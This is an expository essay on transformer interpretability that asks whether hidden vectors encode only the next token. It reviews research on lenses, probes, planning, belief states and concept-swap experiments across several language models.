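Different linear maps can produce different words from the same hidden vector, so linear form is not a sign of the next token. Hernandez and colleagues showed this with what they call an attribute lens, which applies their linear map for one relation to a hidden vector and then applies the unembedding matrix. On the text "Bill Bradley was a", about the American senator, the map for sports revealed basketball, which he had played, and the map for universities revealed Princeton, where he had studied. The logit lens, applied to the same vectors, showed candidates for the next word.

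The attribute lens can find facts that contradict the model's output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer in 2 percent of cases. The attribute lens, applied at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54 percent. The subject's vector therefore often encoded the true answer linearly, even though the model rarely predicted it.

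The same study also gives some support to the weaker claim about late vectors. For the relation between athletes and their sports, the map worked on vectors from layers 7 to 17 but abruptly failed on later ones. When the prompt was changed so that the sport came directly after the athlete's name, the map kept improving in later layers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late layers remove facts about the subject to make room for the prediction, but keep a fact if it is the next token.

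Even so, the predicted token doesn't account for most of what varies in the residual stream. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared the unembedding row of the predicted token with the directions along which hidden vectors vary most from prompt to prompt. In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the row was nearly perpendicular to those directions. Perturbing the much larger part of the vector that is only weakly aligned with the output disrupted the text the models generated, so they were using that part.

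## Whether the vector predicts one token or the text further ahead

In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the vector at "Jordan" already contains "basketball", several tokens before the model has to output it. The next token is "plays", and the model needs little knowledge of Jordan's sport to predict it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* uses this example to explain how models recall facts. Attention brings "Michael" into the vector at "Jordan", and feed-forward layers then use the two names together as a key to add what the model has learned about the person, such as "basketball" and "Chicago". Attention at "of" later retrieves the sport.

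A team at Google DeepMind traced these steps in Pythia 2.8B. They chose 1,500 players of baseball, basketball and American football for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above one half. One attention head in layer 16 retrieved much of the information about the sport from the last token of the name. The team combined that head's matrix with the unembedding rows for the three sports to make a linear probe that needed no training. The probe identified the sport for 98 percent of the players, and it was already about 90 percent accurate on vectors from layer 6. It did only slightly worse when the model read a name on its own, so the model looks up the sport whether or not the prompt is about sport.

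### How later errors shape earlier vectors

Models learn to do this because training reduces the error at every position, and the error at "of" is smaller if the vector at "Jordan" holds the sport in a form that attention can fetch. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out by treating the weights as if each position $i$ had its own copy, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the error at position $j$, the training signal is

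$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \geq i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j .$$

The terms with $j = i$ adjust the computation at each position to improve its own next-token prediction, while those with $j > i$ adjust it to improve predictions at later positions. So "trained to predict the next token" accurately describes the error at each position, but not everything that shapes the vectors there.

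### Reading later tokens from one vector

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a single vector reveals about later tokens. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J-6B continues with "New York City". The researchers tried to recover "York" and "City", as well as "New", from one layer's vector at "in".

They did this in two ways. They trained linear maps from the vector, either to the final vector at a later position or straight to token scores. They also transplanted the vector into an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model continue. Because the wording of the prompt affects the result, they also tried replacing it with ten vectors trained to bring out as much information as possible from the transplanted vector. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method matched the model's own top token,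 using the best layer.

| Method | Next token | 1 token later | 2 later | 3 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to a later final vector | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear map to token scores | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Transplant, ordinary prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Transplant, trained prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

The trained prompt was more than twice as accurate on later tokens as a bigram baseline, which predicts each token from the one before it. The prompt worked best on vectors from the middle layers.

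The transplant figures overstate what the vector alone holds. When Pal and colleagues tested for "City", they supplied the tokens in between, so the model had "New York" as well as the transplanted vector. This probably explains why the ordinary prompt did better at predicting tokens further ahead. The linear maps did not have those tokens, and their accuracy fell by about half between the first later token and the third. As with the tuned lens, some of their correct predictions may reflect common word pairs that the maps themselves learned. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which leaves out much of the harder text.

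In ordinary text, information about specific later tokens fades quickly. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on three models' continuations of 1,000 passages. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead, probes at every layer did no better than guessing from word frequency. A thousand passages is not much training data for a probe that chooses among a whole vocabulary, so a better probe might predict tokens somewhat further ahead.

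### Storage for later or a by-product

Wu and colleagues give two reasons a vector could hold information about later text. In "pre-caching", the model computes something irrelevant to the current prediction because it will help with later predictions. In "breadcrumbs", whatever is most useful for the current prediction also happens to be useful later.

To separate the two, "myopic" training removes the terms with $j > i$ from the training signal. Later positions can still use earlier vectors, but training no longer adjusts those vectors to improve later predictions. If a myopic model performs as well as an ordinary one, pre-caching isn't needed.

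They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At every position the model receives a random number $x_n$. Its target is usually $x_n$ itself, but with some probability it is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. The value $\sin(10x_n)$ is never needed at position $n$, but computing it there saves a later position from computing ten sines at once. Linear probes on the vectors after the first layer confirmed that two-layer transformers with ordinary training did compute it there. The transformers' error was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the sum was the target. Myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, and a model that always answers zero gets 1.26.

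Language gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of the smallest GPT-2:

| Version | Error (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Current prediction only, with earlier vectors supplied by the ordinary model | 3.26 |

Access to earlier positions reduces the error by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so about 94 percent of the benefit doesn't depend on pre-caching. The last row shows that when a separate model can do all the preparation for later text, the next-token error is only 0.02 lower, so this preparation worsens ordinary GPT-2's next-token predictions very little.

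The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. These tests may underestimate the gap because the passages were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room to store information for distant tokens. The myopic Pythia models also started from normally trained weights, so they may still have stored some information for later tokens. The gap may be larger in current models, which have far more parameters.

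Under the by-product account, the vector's contents are more closely related to the next token, since all of them would help predict it. But information can help predict a token without encoding it. For example, Jordan's sport could make "scored" slightly more likely after his name, though the model can also use that fact in many other ways.

### Planning a rhyme

Preparing for later tokens is more useful in poetry. In 2025, Lindsey and others at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers approximated the model's feed-forward layers with a large set of interpretable features and traced which ones led to "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, where the next token is "His".

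They then suppressed the two features at the line break and added one for "green", which changed the final word and the words leading up to it. Doing the same at other positions had no effect. In 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time, and usually wrote a line that suited it. A 2026 experiment with the Jacobian lens likewise changed the words leading up to a rhyme. But Lindsey and others found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

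Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model isn't necessarily planning just because a future token can be read from its vector. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that model doesn't plan. They require a representation of the later word that causes the model to produce both that word (forward planning) and earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). "Basketball" at "Jordan" probably meets only the forward condition, because "plays the sport of" would make sense for any athlete. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires that changing the feature for a future token also affect the tokens before it.

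Hanna and Ameisen looked for both kinds in Qwen-3 models with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant", so getting the first token right requires a guess about the second. The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely, and strengthening them on prompts that a model had got wrong made it much more likely. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze the model's other features, so the "accountant" features acted at least partly through those other features.

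The same models did little backward planning in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 percent. The words between the two line endings also changed, but the changes didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach.

Ma and Rui found an even sharper difference between encoding a rhyme and using it. In the largest models of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, linear probes could predict the rhyming word much better from the vector at the line break than from the vectors that followed. They then replaced that vector with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63 percent of cases. Five attention heads accounted for most of this effect by copying the sound of the first line's last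 word to the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, but replacing the vector at the last word of the first line worked at every layer. These models apparently read the rhyme from that earlier vector when they produce the rhyming word.

This may explain why Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more generous conclusion in *What's the Plan?*, calling implicit planning universal and reporting it in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. They changed rhymes, and the words before them, by adding a vector at the end of the preceding line. But in most of the open models they tested, according to Ma and Rui, the effective position was the last word of that line. That word's vector would encode its own sound whether or not the model had chosen a rhyme.

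How far ahead a vector's information extends also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), small models trained on artificial grammars held information mainly about the next few tokens, while those trained to find paths held a good deal about later steps. The models also kept information about correct continuations that they didn't go on to produce. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* probed models during written step-by-step reasoning and found a mostly short planning horizon.

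### Belief states

A model could also prepare for many possible futures without storing any particular later token, just by tracking the state of the process that produces the text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, make this idea precise with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is always in one of several states, and at each step it outputs a token and moves to its next state with fixed probabilities. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each state, and this list of probabilities is called the belief state.

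If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row, and $T^{(x)}$ is a table of the probabilities of outputting token $x$ while moving from one state to another, then seeing $x$ changes the belief to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where multiplying by the column of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, adds up the entries. This is Bayes' rule. The denominator is the probability of $x$ under the old belief.

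One of their examples outputs 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three states, one for each kind of digit that can come next. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01" knows these are the fixed 0 and the fixed 1, since no other neighbouring pair can read "01". A random digit comes next, followed by a 0. Seeing "10" instead leaves two equally likely explanations. Either the 1 was fixed and the 0 random, in which case 0 and 1 follow, or the 1 was random and the 0 fixed, in which case 1 and a random digit follow.

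| Text so far | Belief (fixed 0 next, fixed 1 next, random next) | Probability that the next token is 1 | Probability that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "10" | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| "01" | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |

All three rows have the same next-token distribution. The probability that the next token is 1 equals the second entry of the belief plus half of the third. Different beliefs can give the same sum, so the next-token distribution doesn't determine the belief.

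The difference between "01" and "10" matters one step later. If the next token is 0 in both cases, the token after "010" must be 0, and the token after "100" must be 1. A predictor that treated "01" and "10" as equivalent could only guess. To keep error low over a whole text, a predictor must therefore distinguish any two histories with different futures, even when their next-token predictions agree.

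For a recurrent network, which carries only its current state forward, this means the state must hold the difference. A transformer can attend to the earlier tokens again and recompute the difference. Shai and colleagues accept that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis to test. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) summarises their work more strongly, as showing that transformers minimising next-token error must represent the probabilities of the entire future. It also interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs.

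### Whether trained networks keep the histories apart

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two processes and used linear regression to look for the belief states in the transformers' vectors. The first process, Mess3, has three states and three tokens. The possible belief states for Mess3 form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the researchers found the same fractal in a plane within the space of the final layer's 64-number vectors. The pattern emerged gradually during training and collapsed when they shuffled which belief state went with which text.

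In Mess3, texts that lead to different beliefs also have different next-token distributions, and the distances between those distributions largely match the distances between the network's vectors. The fractal therefore isn't evidence against the claim that the vector encodes only the next token.

The second process does separate the two, because many of its 36 belief states share a next-token distribution. It outputs two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The researchers measured how far apart the network placed each pair of belief states. Differences between the true beliefs explained these distances well ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit), while differences between next-token distributions explained them poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the network distinguished between histories with the same next-token distribution.

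But the regression succeeded only on the vectors from all layers joined together. It didn't find the full arrangement in any single layer, including the final one, where differences that don't affect the next token are no longer useful. Joining the layers also gives the regression more numbers to work with, which makes a good fit easier. The result is therefore stronger evidence about everything the network computes at a position than about any one hidden vector. Shai and colleagues also cite a hand-built transformer that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear form isn't necessary.

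In the belief-state view, the vectors at a position encode where the text is in the process that generates it, which amounts to a probability for every possible continuation. The next-token distribution is one summary of those probabilities. For real text, the state of the generating process would have to include things such as who is writing. Shai and colleagues note that a model trained on many users' text would have to infer which user wrote the text and what state that user is in.

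### From small machines to language

These experiments used three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that a hidden Markov model can describe any body of text if it is allowed infinitely many states. The view is therefore very general, but it yields no specific predictions about a language model until someone specifies the states. Language would need far more states than a vector has dimensions, so a model could hold only a compressed belief, and the theory doesn't yet specify what the compression discards. The researchers also didn't change the vectors to test whether the networks used the beliefs found in them.

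*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) gets closer to real language by adding a hidden variable with eight possible states to natural-looking text. The researchers can then calculate what an ideal observer would believe about the state at every token. They fitted a linear map from a language model's vectors to these beliefs on 4,000 documents and tested it on another 1,000. At the best layer, the map explained about half of the variation in the beliefs ($R^2 = 0.49$). The state it rated most probable was correct 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for the ideal observer and 12.5 percent for random guessing. Guesses from a control model also beat chance, even though its vectors fitted the beliefs poorly, so the $R^2$ is the more informative figure. A single layer's vector can evidently hold a noisy version of the belief, at least when the hidden variable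 is this simple.

Tests on large models are less favourable. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, evidence about a coin with an unknown bias. An ideal observer who starts with no preference and has seen $k$ heads in $n$ tosses expects heads next with probability

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimated probability of heads of 0.5. After one more head, the first estimate rises to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51. The current prediction doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, so these two cases differ in the same way as "10" and "01".

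Li and colleagues measured how much evidence a model's estimate reflected by adding new tosses and seeing how far the estimate moved. For an ideal observer, 64 earlier tosses count as 64, whether the prompt lists every result or gives only the totals. In the nine models, they counted as 20 to 53 when listed and as 9 to 151 when summarised, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the totals were first written into the text in a reasoning step, the same tosses counted as 58 to 67 in either form.

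The researchers conclude that the models hold an answer without the evidence for it and work out the strength of that evidence by rereading the text. The models' answers alone can't rule out that the vectors hold the full evidence in a form the models fail to use, but an intervention also supports the researchers' conclusion. Li and colleagues added a steering vector to the hidden vectors to produce the estimate that a different record of tosses would have given. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses undid the change, while a neutral passage of similar length left it in place. The change persisted in Qwen3.8-27B, a model in which three of every four layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier positions. This difference would be expected if attention lets a model reread evidence instead of storing it, but a single model of this kind can't establish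 the cause.

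## Words a vector makes the model likely to say, now or later

In the Michael Jordan example, the vector at "Jordan" holds "basketball" while the model predicts "plays". The model may never write "basketball", because the text could turn to Jordan's shoes or retirement, but it would write the word if the text continued with "plays the sport of". This suggests a weaker claim than the original, that part of a hidden vector encodes words the model is likely to say in some context, whether or not one of them comes next.

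A disposition concerns what would happen if something changed, so the natural way to measure it is to change something and observe the effect. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses calculus to estimate how a small change in a hidden vector would affect the tokens the model produces at that position and at later ones, on average over many texts. Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

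### From a small change to a list of words

Take a single text first. Let $x^\ell_t$ be the hidden vector after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $x^L_{t'}$ the final vector at the same position or a later one, $t'$. If a researcher adds a small vector $\delta$ to $x^\ell_t$ and runs the remaining layers, the final vector changes by about

$$\Delta x^L_{t'} \approx \frac{\partial x^L_{t'}}{\partial x^\ell_t}\,\delta.$$

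The fraction is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of the final vector changes as the $j$-th number of the middle-layer vector changes. Multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix gives, apart from normalisation, the change in every token's logit.

A Jacobian computed from one text combines a direction's effect on the name of a concept with effects that depend on how that text uses the concept. For example, if a direction represents spiders, a push in that direction might raise the logit of "8" after "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The same push would raise "spider" after "It spun a web, so it must be a". Averaging over many texts separates these effects. If the push raises "spider" by 3 in two of three texts and "8" by 3 in the third, its average effect is 2 on "spider" and 1 on "8". In a large collection,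 few of the texts that involve spiders are about how many legs they have, so the average effect on "8" shrinks while the effect on "spider" remains.

The J-lens therefore averages the Jacobian over starting positions, over the same and all later positions, and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens that resemble the model's training data:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial x^L_{t'}}{\partial x^\ell_t}\right].$$

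This gives one matrix per layer. To read a hidden vector, one multiplies it by the matrix and then applies the model's own last steps:

$$\text{lens}(x^\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(U\,N(J_\ell\, x^\ell)\big).$$

The output is a score for every token, and researchers usually look at the top few. Each row of $UJ_\ell$ is one token's J-lens vector, a direction at layer $\ell$. A token scores high when the hidden vector extends far along that direction.

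The lens multiplies the Jacobian by the whole vector, which the calculus doesn't support, because the Jacobian describes only the effect of small changes. For $y = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the derivative is 6, and multiplying it by $x$ gives 18, while $y$ is 9. So the readout doesn't approximate the model's output for the text at hand. Golden's matrices reproduce that output exactly for one text but fail on the next. The J-lens uses one fixed map for all texts, which makes it less accurate on any single one.

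*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that an effect survives the averaging only if it points the same way in different texts and at different distances. An effect that makes a token more likely two positions later but less likely three positions later partly cancels out. In measurements on several open models, J-lens directions were more consistent across texts and distances than random directions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) splits the readout into predictions of the next few tokens and a small number of concepts, so some of what the J-lens picks up is ordinary short-range prediction. A modified lens based on this analysis recovered intermediate concepts better than the original.

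The later positions seem to matter a good deal. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind writes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that, in Anthropic's tests, versions of the lens that count only the effect at the same position did only slightly better than the logit lens. We would expect this from the Jordan example.

### Three lenses on the same vector

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens all end with the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. They differ in what they do to the vector before that.

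| Lens | Input to the final normalisation | Where the map comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $x^\ell$ | No map |
| Tuned lens | $A_\ell x^\ell + b_\ell$ | Training to match the model's final prediction |
| J-lens | $J_\ell x^\ell$ | Average effect of small changes |

The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector as it is. Because each layer adds its output $F_k$ to the residual stream, the Jacobian at a single position is

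$$\frac{\partial x^L_t}{\partial x^\ell_t} = I + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x^\ell_t}.$$

The logit lens keeps only the first term. Near the top of the network, few layers remain, so the sum is small and the two lenses give nearly the same results.

The toy model in which the vector's third number records that a text is about the Eiffel Tower shows how the J-lens differs from the tuned lens. Suppose layer 2 adds (2, 0, 0) whenever the third number is above 0.5. After layer 1 the vector is (0, 1, 1). Changing the third number from 1 to 1.01 doesn't change what layer 2 adds, so the Jacobian contains no link from the tower to "Paris", and the J-lens gives "Rome", as the logit lens does. A tuned lens can learn that link in training, so it already gives "Paris" after layer 1. Nanda argues more generally that a regression captures everything later layers will compute from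 a concept, while a tiny change leaves their nonlinear steps unchanged.

The protection is only partial. If layer 2 added twice the third number regardless of its size, the Jacobian would contain the lookup and the J-lens would also give "Paris". Real layers fall somewhere between these two extremes.

The Anthropic researchers compared the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a question whose intermediate step is Mars and whose answer is "red". The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" lower down. The tuned lens gave "red" from a little over a third of the way up the model. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, repeats part of the comparison on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. After "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "spiders" appeared in the J-lens at layer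 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24. The logit lens didn't show "spider" until after layer 26.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes a larger comparison, using six kinds of task in which the model has to work out a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these words best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and associations, and large for the other four, which included rhymes and the order of operations in arithmetic. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing for associations and rhymes, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

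The ranking reversed when the task was to predict the next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. One would not expect this reversal in Sonnet 4.5 if middle-layer vectors mainly held drafts of the next token, because a lens that read the vectors well should then predict that token well too.

In the first third of the network, the tuned lens had a matrix close to the identity, and nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text. Good early predictions from a tuned lens may therefore have little to do with the vector it is applied to.

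The J-lens doesn't always add much. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looks for prompts on which Minerva-7B, a small open model, holds a correct answer that it suppresses. When the correct token had to rank in the top ten, the J-lens found 25 such prompts and the logit lens found 21. On the four prompts that only the J-lens found, the correct token ranked 8th or 9th under the J-lens and 17th to 21st under the logit lens, so a looser cutoff would have eliminated the difference.

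### Where the next token takes over

The Anthropic researchers number Sonnet 4.5's layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of its depth. Up to about layer 38, the J-lens output is mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, the top words tend to be topics and intermediate results, and the same word often ranks first at several neighbouring positions. The lens's accuracy at predicting the model's next token rises slowly over these layers, then jumps in the last few layers of the model.

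A single position can show the whole sequence. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and they read the vectors at "ook", a piece of "crookedly". None of the arithmetic appeared in the copied sentence, but the top words for the vectors were "arithmetic" and "math" at first, then "nine", then "seven", and in the final layers "edly", the next token.

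By this measure, the weaker claim that only late vectors encode the next token is true of Sonnet 4.5 if "late" means roughly the last 8 percent of the layers. The researchers chose this approximate boundary after looking at the data, and they say next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle layers too.

They also don't know whether the first third of the network lacks such words or the lens misses them. An experiment that doesn't depend on the lens suggests that something changes around layer 38. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the hidden vector lay between the vectors for the two countries, in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38 on, it stayed close to one country's vector and switched abruptly to the other's when the mixture passed some threshold. The hidden vector apparently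 comes to represent a single country at about the depth where the J-lens starts to produce sensible words.

### Swapping one word for another

A readable word may still play no part in the computation. To test this, the researchers exchanged two words inside the hidden vector and let the model carry on. For "spider" and "ant", let $V$ be the matrix whose two columns are their J-lens vectors at that layer. The swap is

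$$c = V^{+}x, \qquad x' = x + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $V^{+}$ (the pseudoinverse of $V$) extracts the vector's two coordinates along those directions and $\sigma$ exchanges them. If the J-lens vectors were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the hidden vector (3, 0.5, 7) would become (0.5, 3, 7). The 7, which stands for everything else in the vector, stays the same. The researchers made the exchange at every position and across a band of middle layers.

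After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. When "spider" and "ant" are swapped, it answers 6, the right number for ants, even though "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On 50 two-step questions like this one, with the replacement drawn at random from the same category, the swap made the corresponding new answer rank first in 54 percent of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

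Other swaps affected words that the model writes before the swapped one. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continues "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already gives "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. This is a single example of what Hanna and Ameisen call backward planning, and it agrees with the 2025 rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

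Another prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The middle layers held "big" and "bigger" in English, and replacing those with "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). This extends the work of Wendler and colleagues, who read English words from the middle layers of Llama-2 but did not change them. Nanda is less sure what the result means, because the English and Chinese words for "big" may have similar directions, in which case editing one partly edits the other.

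The clearest sequence comes from arithmetic. Opus 4.5 completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the J-lens readout, 21 reached first place around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers, which is the order in which a person would calculate them. The researchers also replaced hidden vectors with those from other runs, a method that doesn't need the lens, and found that each step mattered at the depths where the lens showed it.

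If many parts of the model use the same direction for a concept, the same swap should work for different questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about capital, language and continent to those for China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words, and it mostly failed where the original word was weak in the readout before the swap.

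The swap formula may cause some of these failures. Wang and Reid point out in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) that a swap doesn't always push towards the new word. If the coordinate for the old word, "spider", is 0.5 and the one for the new word, "ant", is 1, swapping them strengthens "spider". They propose an edit that always moves the vector from the old direction towards the new one. In all five models on which they tried both methods, this edit made the model name the new item more often than the swap did when the task was simply to name an item from a category.

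### Words and the remainder

These experiments show that the J-lens directions can change an answer, but other directions might do it just as well. To test this, the Anthropic researchers built a representation of the unspoken concept without using the lens. For "China", they averaged the hidden vectors from a set of prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the result into the closest match they could build by adding up 25 J-lens vectors with positive weights, and the remainder. The first part accounted for a small share of the total.

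They then repeated the swaps on 90 two-step questions, using each part separately.

| What the researchers swapped | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| The two tokens' J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The last row suggests that later layers mostly don't read the remainder directly. The effect of swapping the remainder falls from 28 percent to 6 percent when the concept's J-lens coordinates are held fixed, so most of it probably passes through those coordinates. Some later layer probably picks up the new concept from the remainder and writes it in the word-like form, which the layers after that use. But holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the old concept in place, where it can outweigh any direct effect of the remainder,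 so the true direct effect could be somewhat larger than 6 percent.

For tasks of this type, then, most of the vector's effect on the answer comes from a small, word-like part of it. This partly supports the original idea that the vector encodes the token the model will predict, because that part is close to the vocabulary. But the words it encodes are "China" and "spider", not the answers the model is about to write.

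The same doesn't hold for every task. The model can continue a Spanish passage even when a swap has changed the language in its J-lens coordinates, and it can break lines at the right length even when a swap has changed the number there.

### Whether the swap carries the answer with it

The swaps would be much weaker evidence if the J-lens vector for "spider" contained a little of "8" and the one for "ant" a little of "6", because swapping the animals would then swap the answers directly, without an intermediate step. The Anthropic researchers checked this by applying swaps in different ranges of layers. If the animal swap worked this way, it should start to work at the same depth as a swap of "8" for "6", but it took effect about 17 percent earlier at the median.

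Nanda considers a subtler version, in which a vector might represent Frenchness in general and, separately, the fact that the question asks for a capital, with "Paris" simply the sum of the two. The model would then find the country and the type of answer in parallel, without ever going from France to Paris. If so, swapping "France" for another country and swapping "Paris" for another city should change the answer about equally well. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the country worked significantly better, which Nanda takes as evidence for a real intermediate step.

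*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) deals with the problem in another way, in a test on models that read images. The test uses 40 questions about national flags, such as which administrative division contains the capital of the country shown. The researchers used a related lens to choose which components to edit, and excluded the tokens of the final answer from that choice. Editing the country alone could still redirect the answer, and editing the capital as well made the result easier to control.

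Edits can also fail in the opposite way, by making the model more likely to say a word without getting it to reason from that word. When Wang and Reid changed "Brazil" to "Mexico" in a two-step question about language, the model should have answered "Spanish". In such cases, their stronger edit often made the model write the new concept itself. They mainly studied Mamba models with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, which carry a running state forward instead of using attention. Claude models are much larger and have a different design, so the balance between saying a word and reasoning from it could easily differ.

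### The replication on Qwen

Nanda and two students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the lens from only 25 texts. That is probably enough, since in Anthropic's tests a lens computed from as few as 10 texts beat the other two lenses.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B | Nanda's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Words in another language | Reading and swapping both worked | Counts as a success |
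| Correcting a typo | Worked | Counts as a success |
| Associations | Low scores | Counts as a success; the test accepted only one right word, and related words ranked high |
| Swapping an item the model has chosen | Weak but positive effect | – |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying | Moderate success | – |
| Division of the layers into bands | Similar but less clean | Perhaps four or five overlapping bands |
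| Two-step facts | Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate | The questions were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris |
| Rhymes | Failed | Possibly an error in the experiment or a weaker model |
| Arithmetic | Failed | The same |

The result for two-step facts is the most awkward, because it is what one would expect if Qwen had no separate intermediate step. In Claude, the opposite result was the main evidence against this possibility. Nanda's explanation is plausible, because Qwen could answer only fairly simple questions of this kind without writing out its reasoning, but it needs to be tested on harder ones. Nanda still considers the central finding replicated: the model stores intermediate results in a form that the J-lens can partly read.

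Arithmetic has proved difficult in other small models too. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied multi-digit addition in Olmo-3-7B without the J-lens. Linear probes could detect whether a column had a 1 carried into it. But when Dalton replaced the hidden vectors just before the calculation with those from a problem with the opposite carry, in 64 attempts the model never gave the full answer that the change implied. A swap trained for this purpose succeeded in at most 12.5 percent of cases. The model may spread information about the carry across many places, or it may not add column by column.

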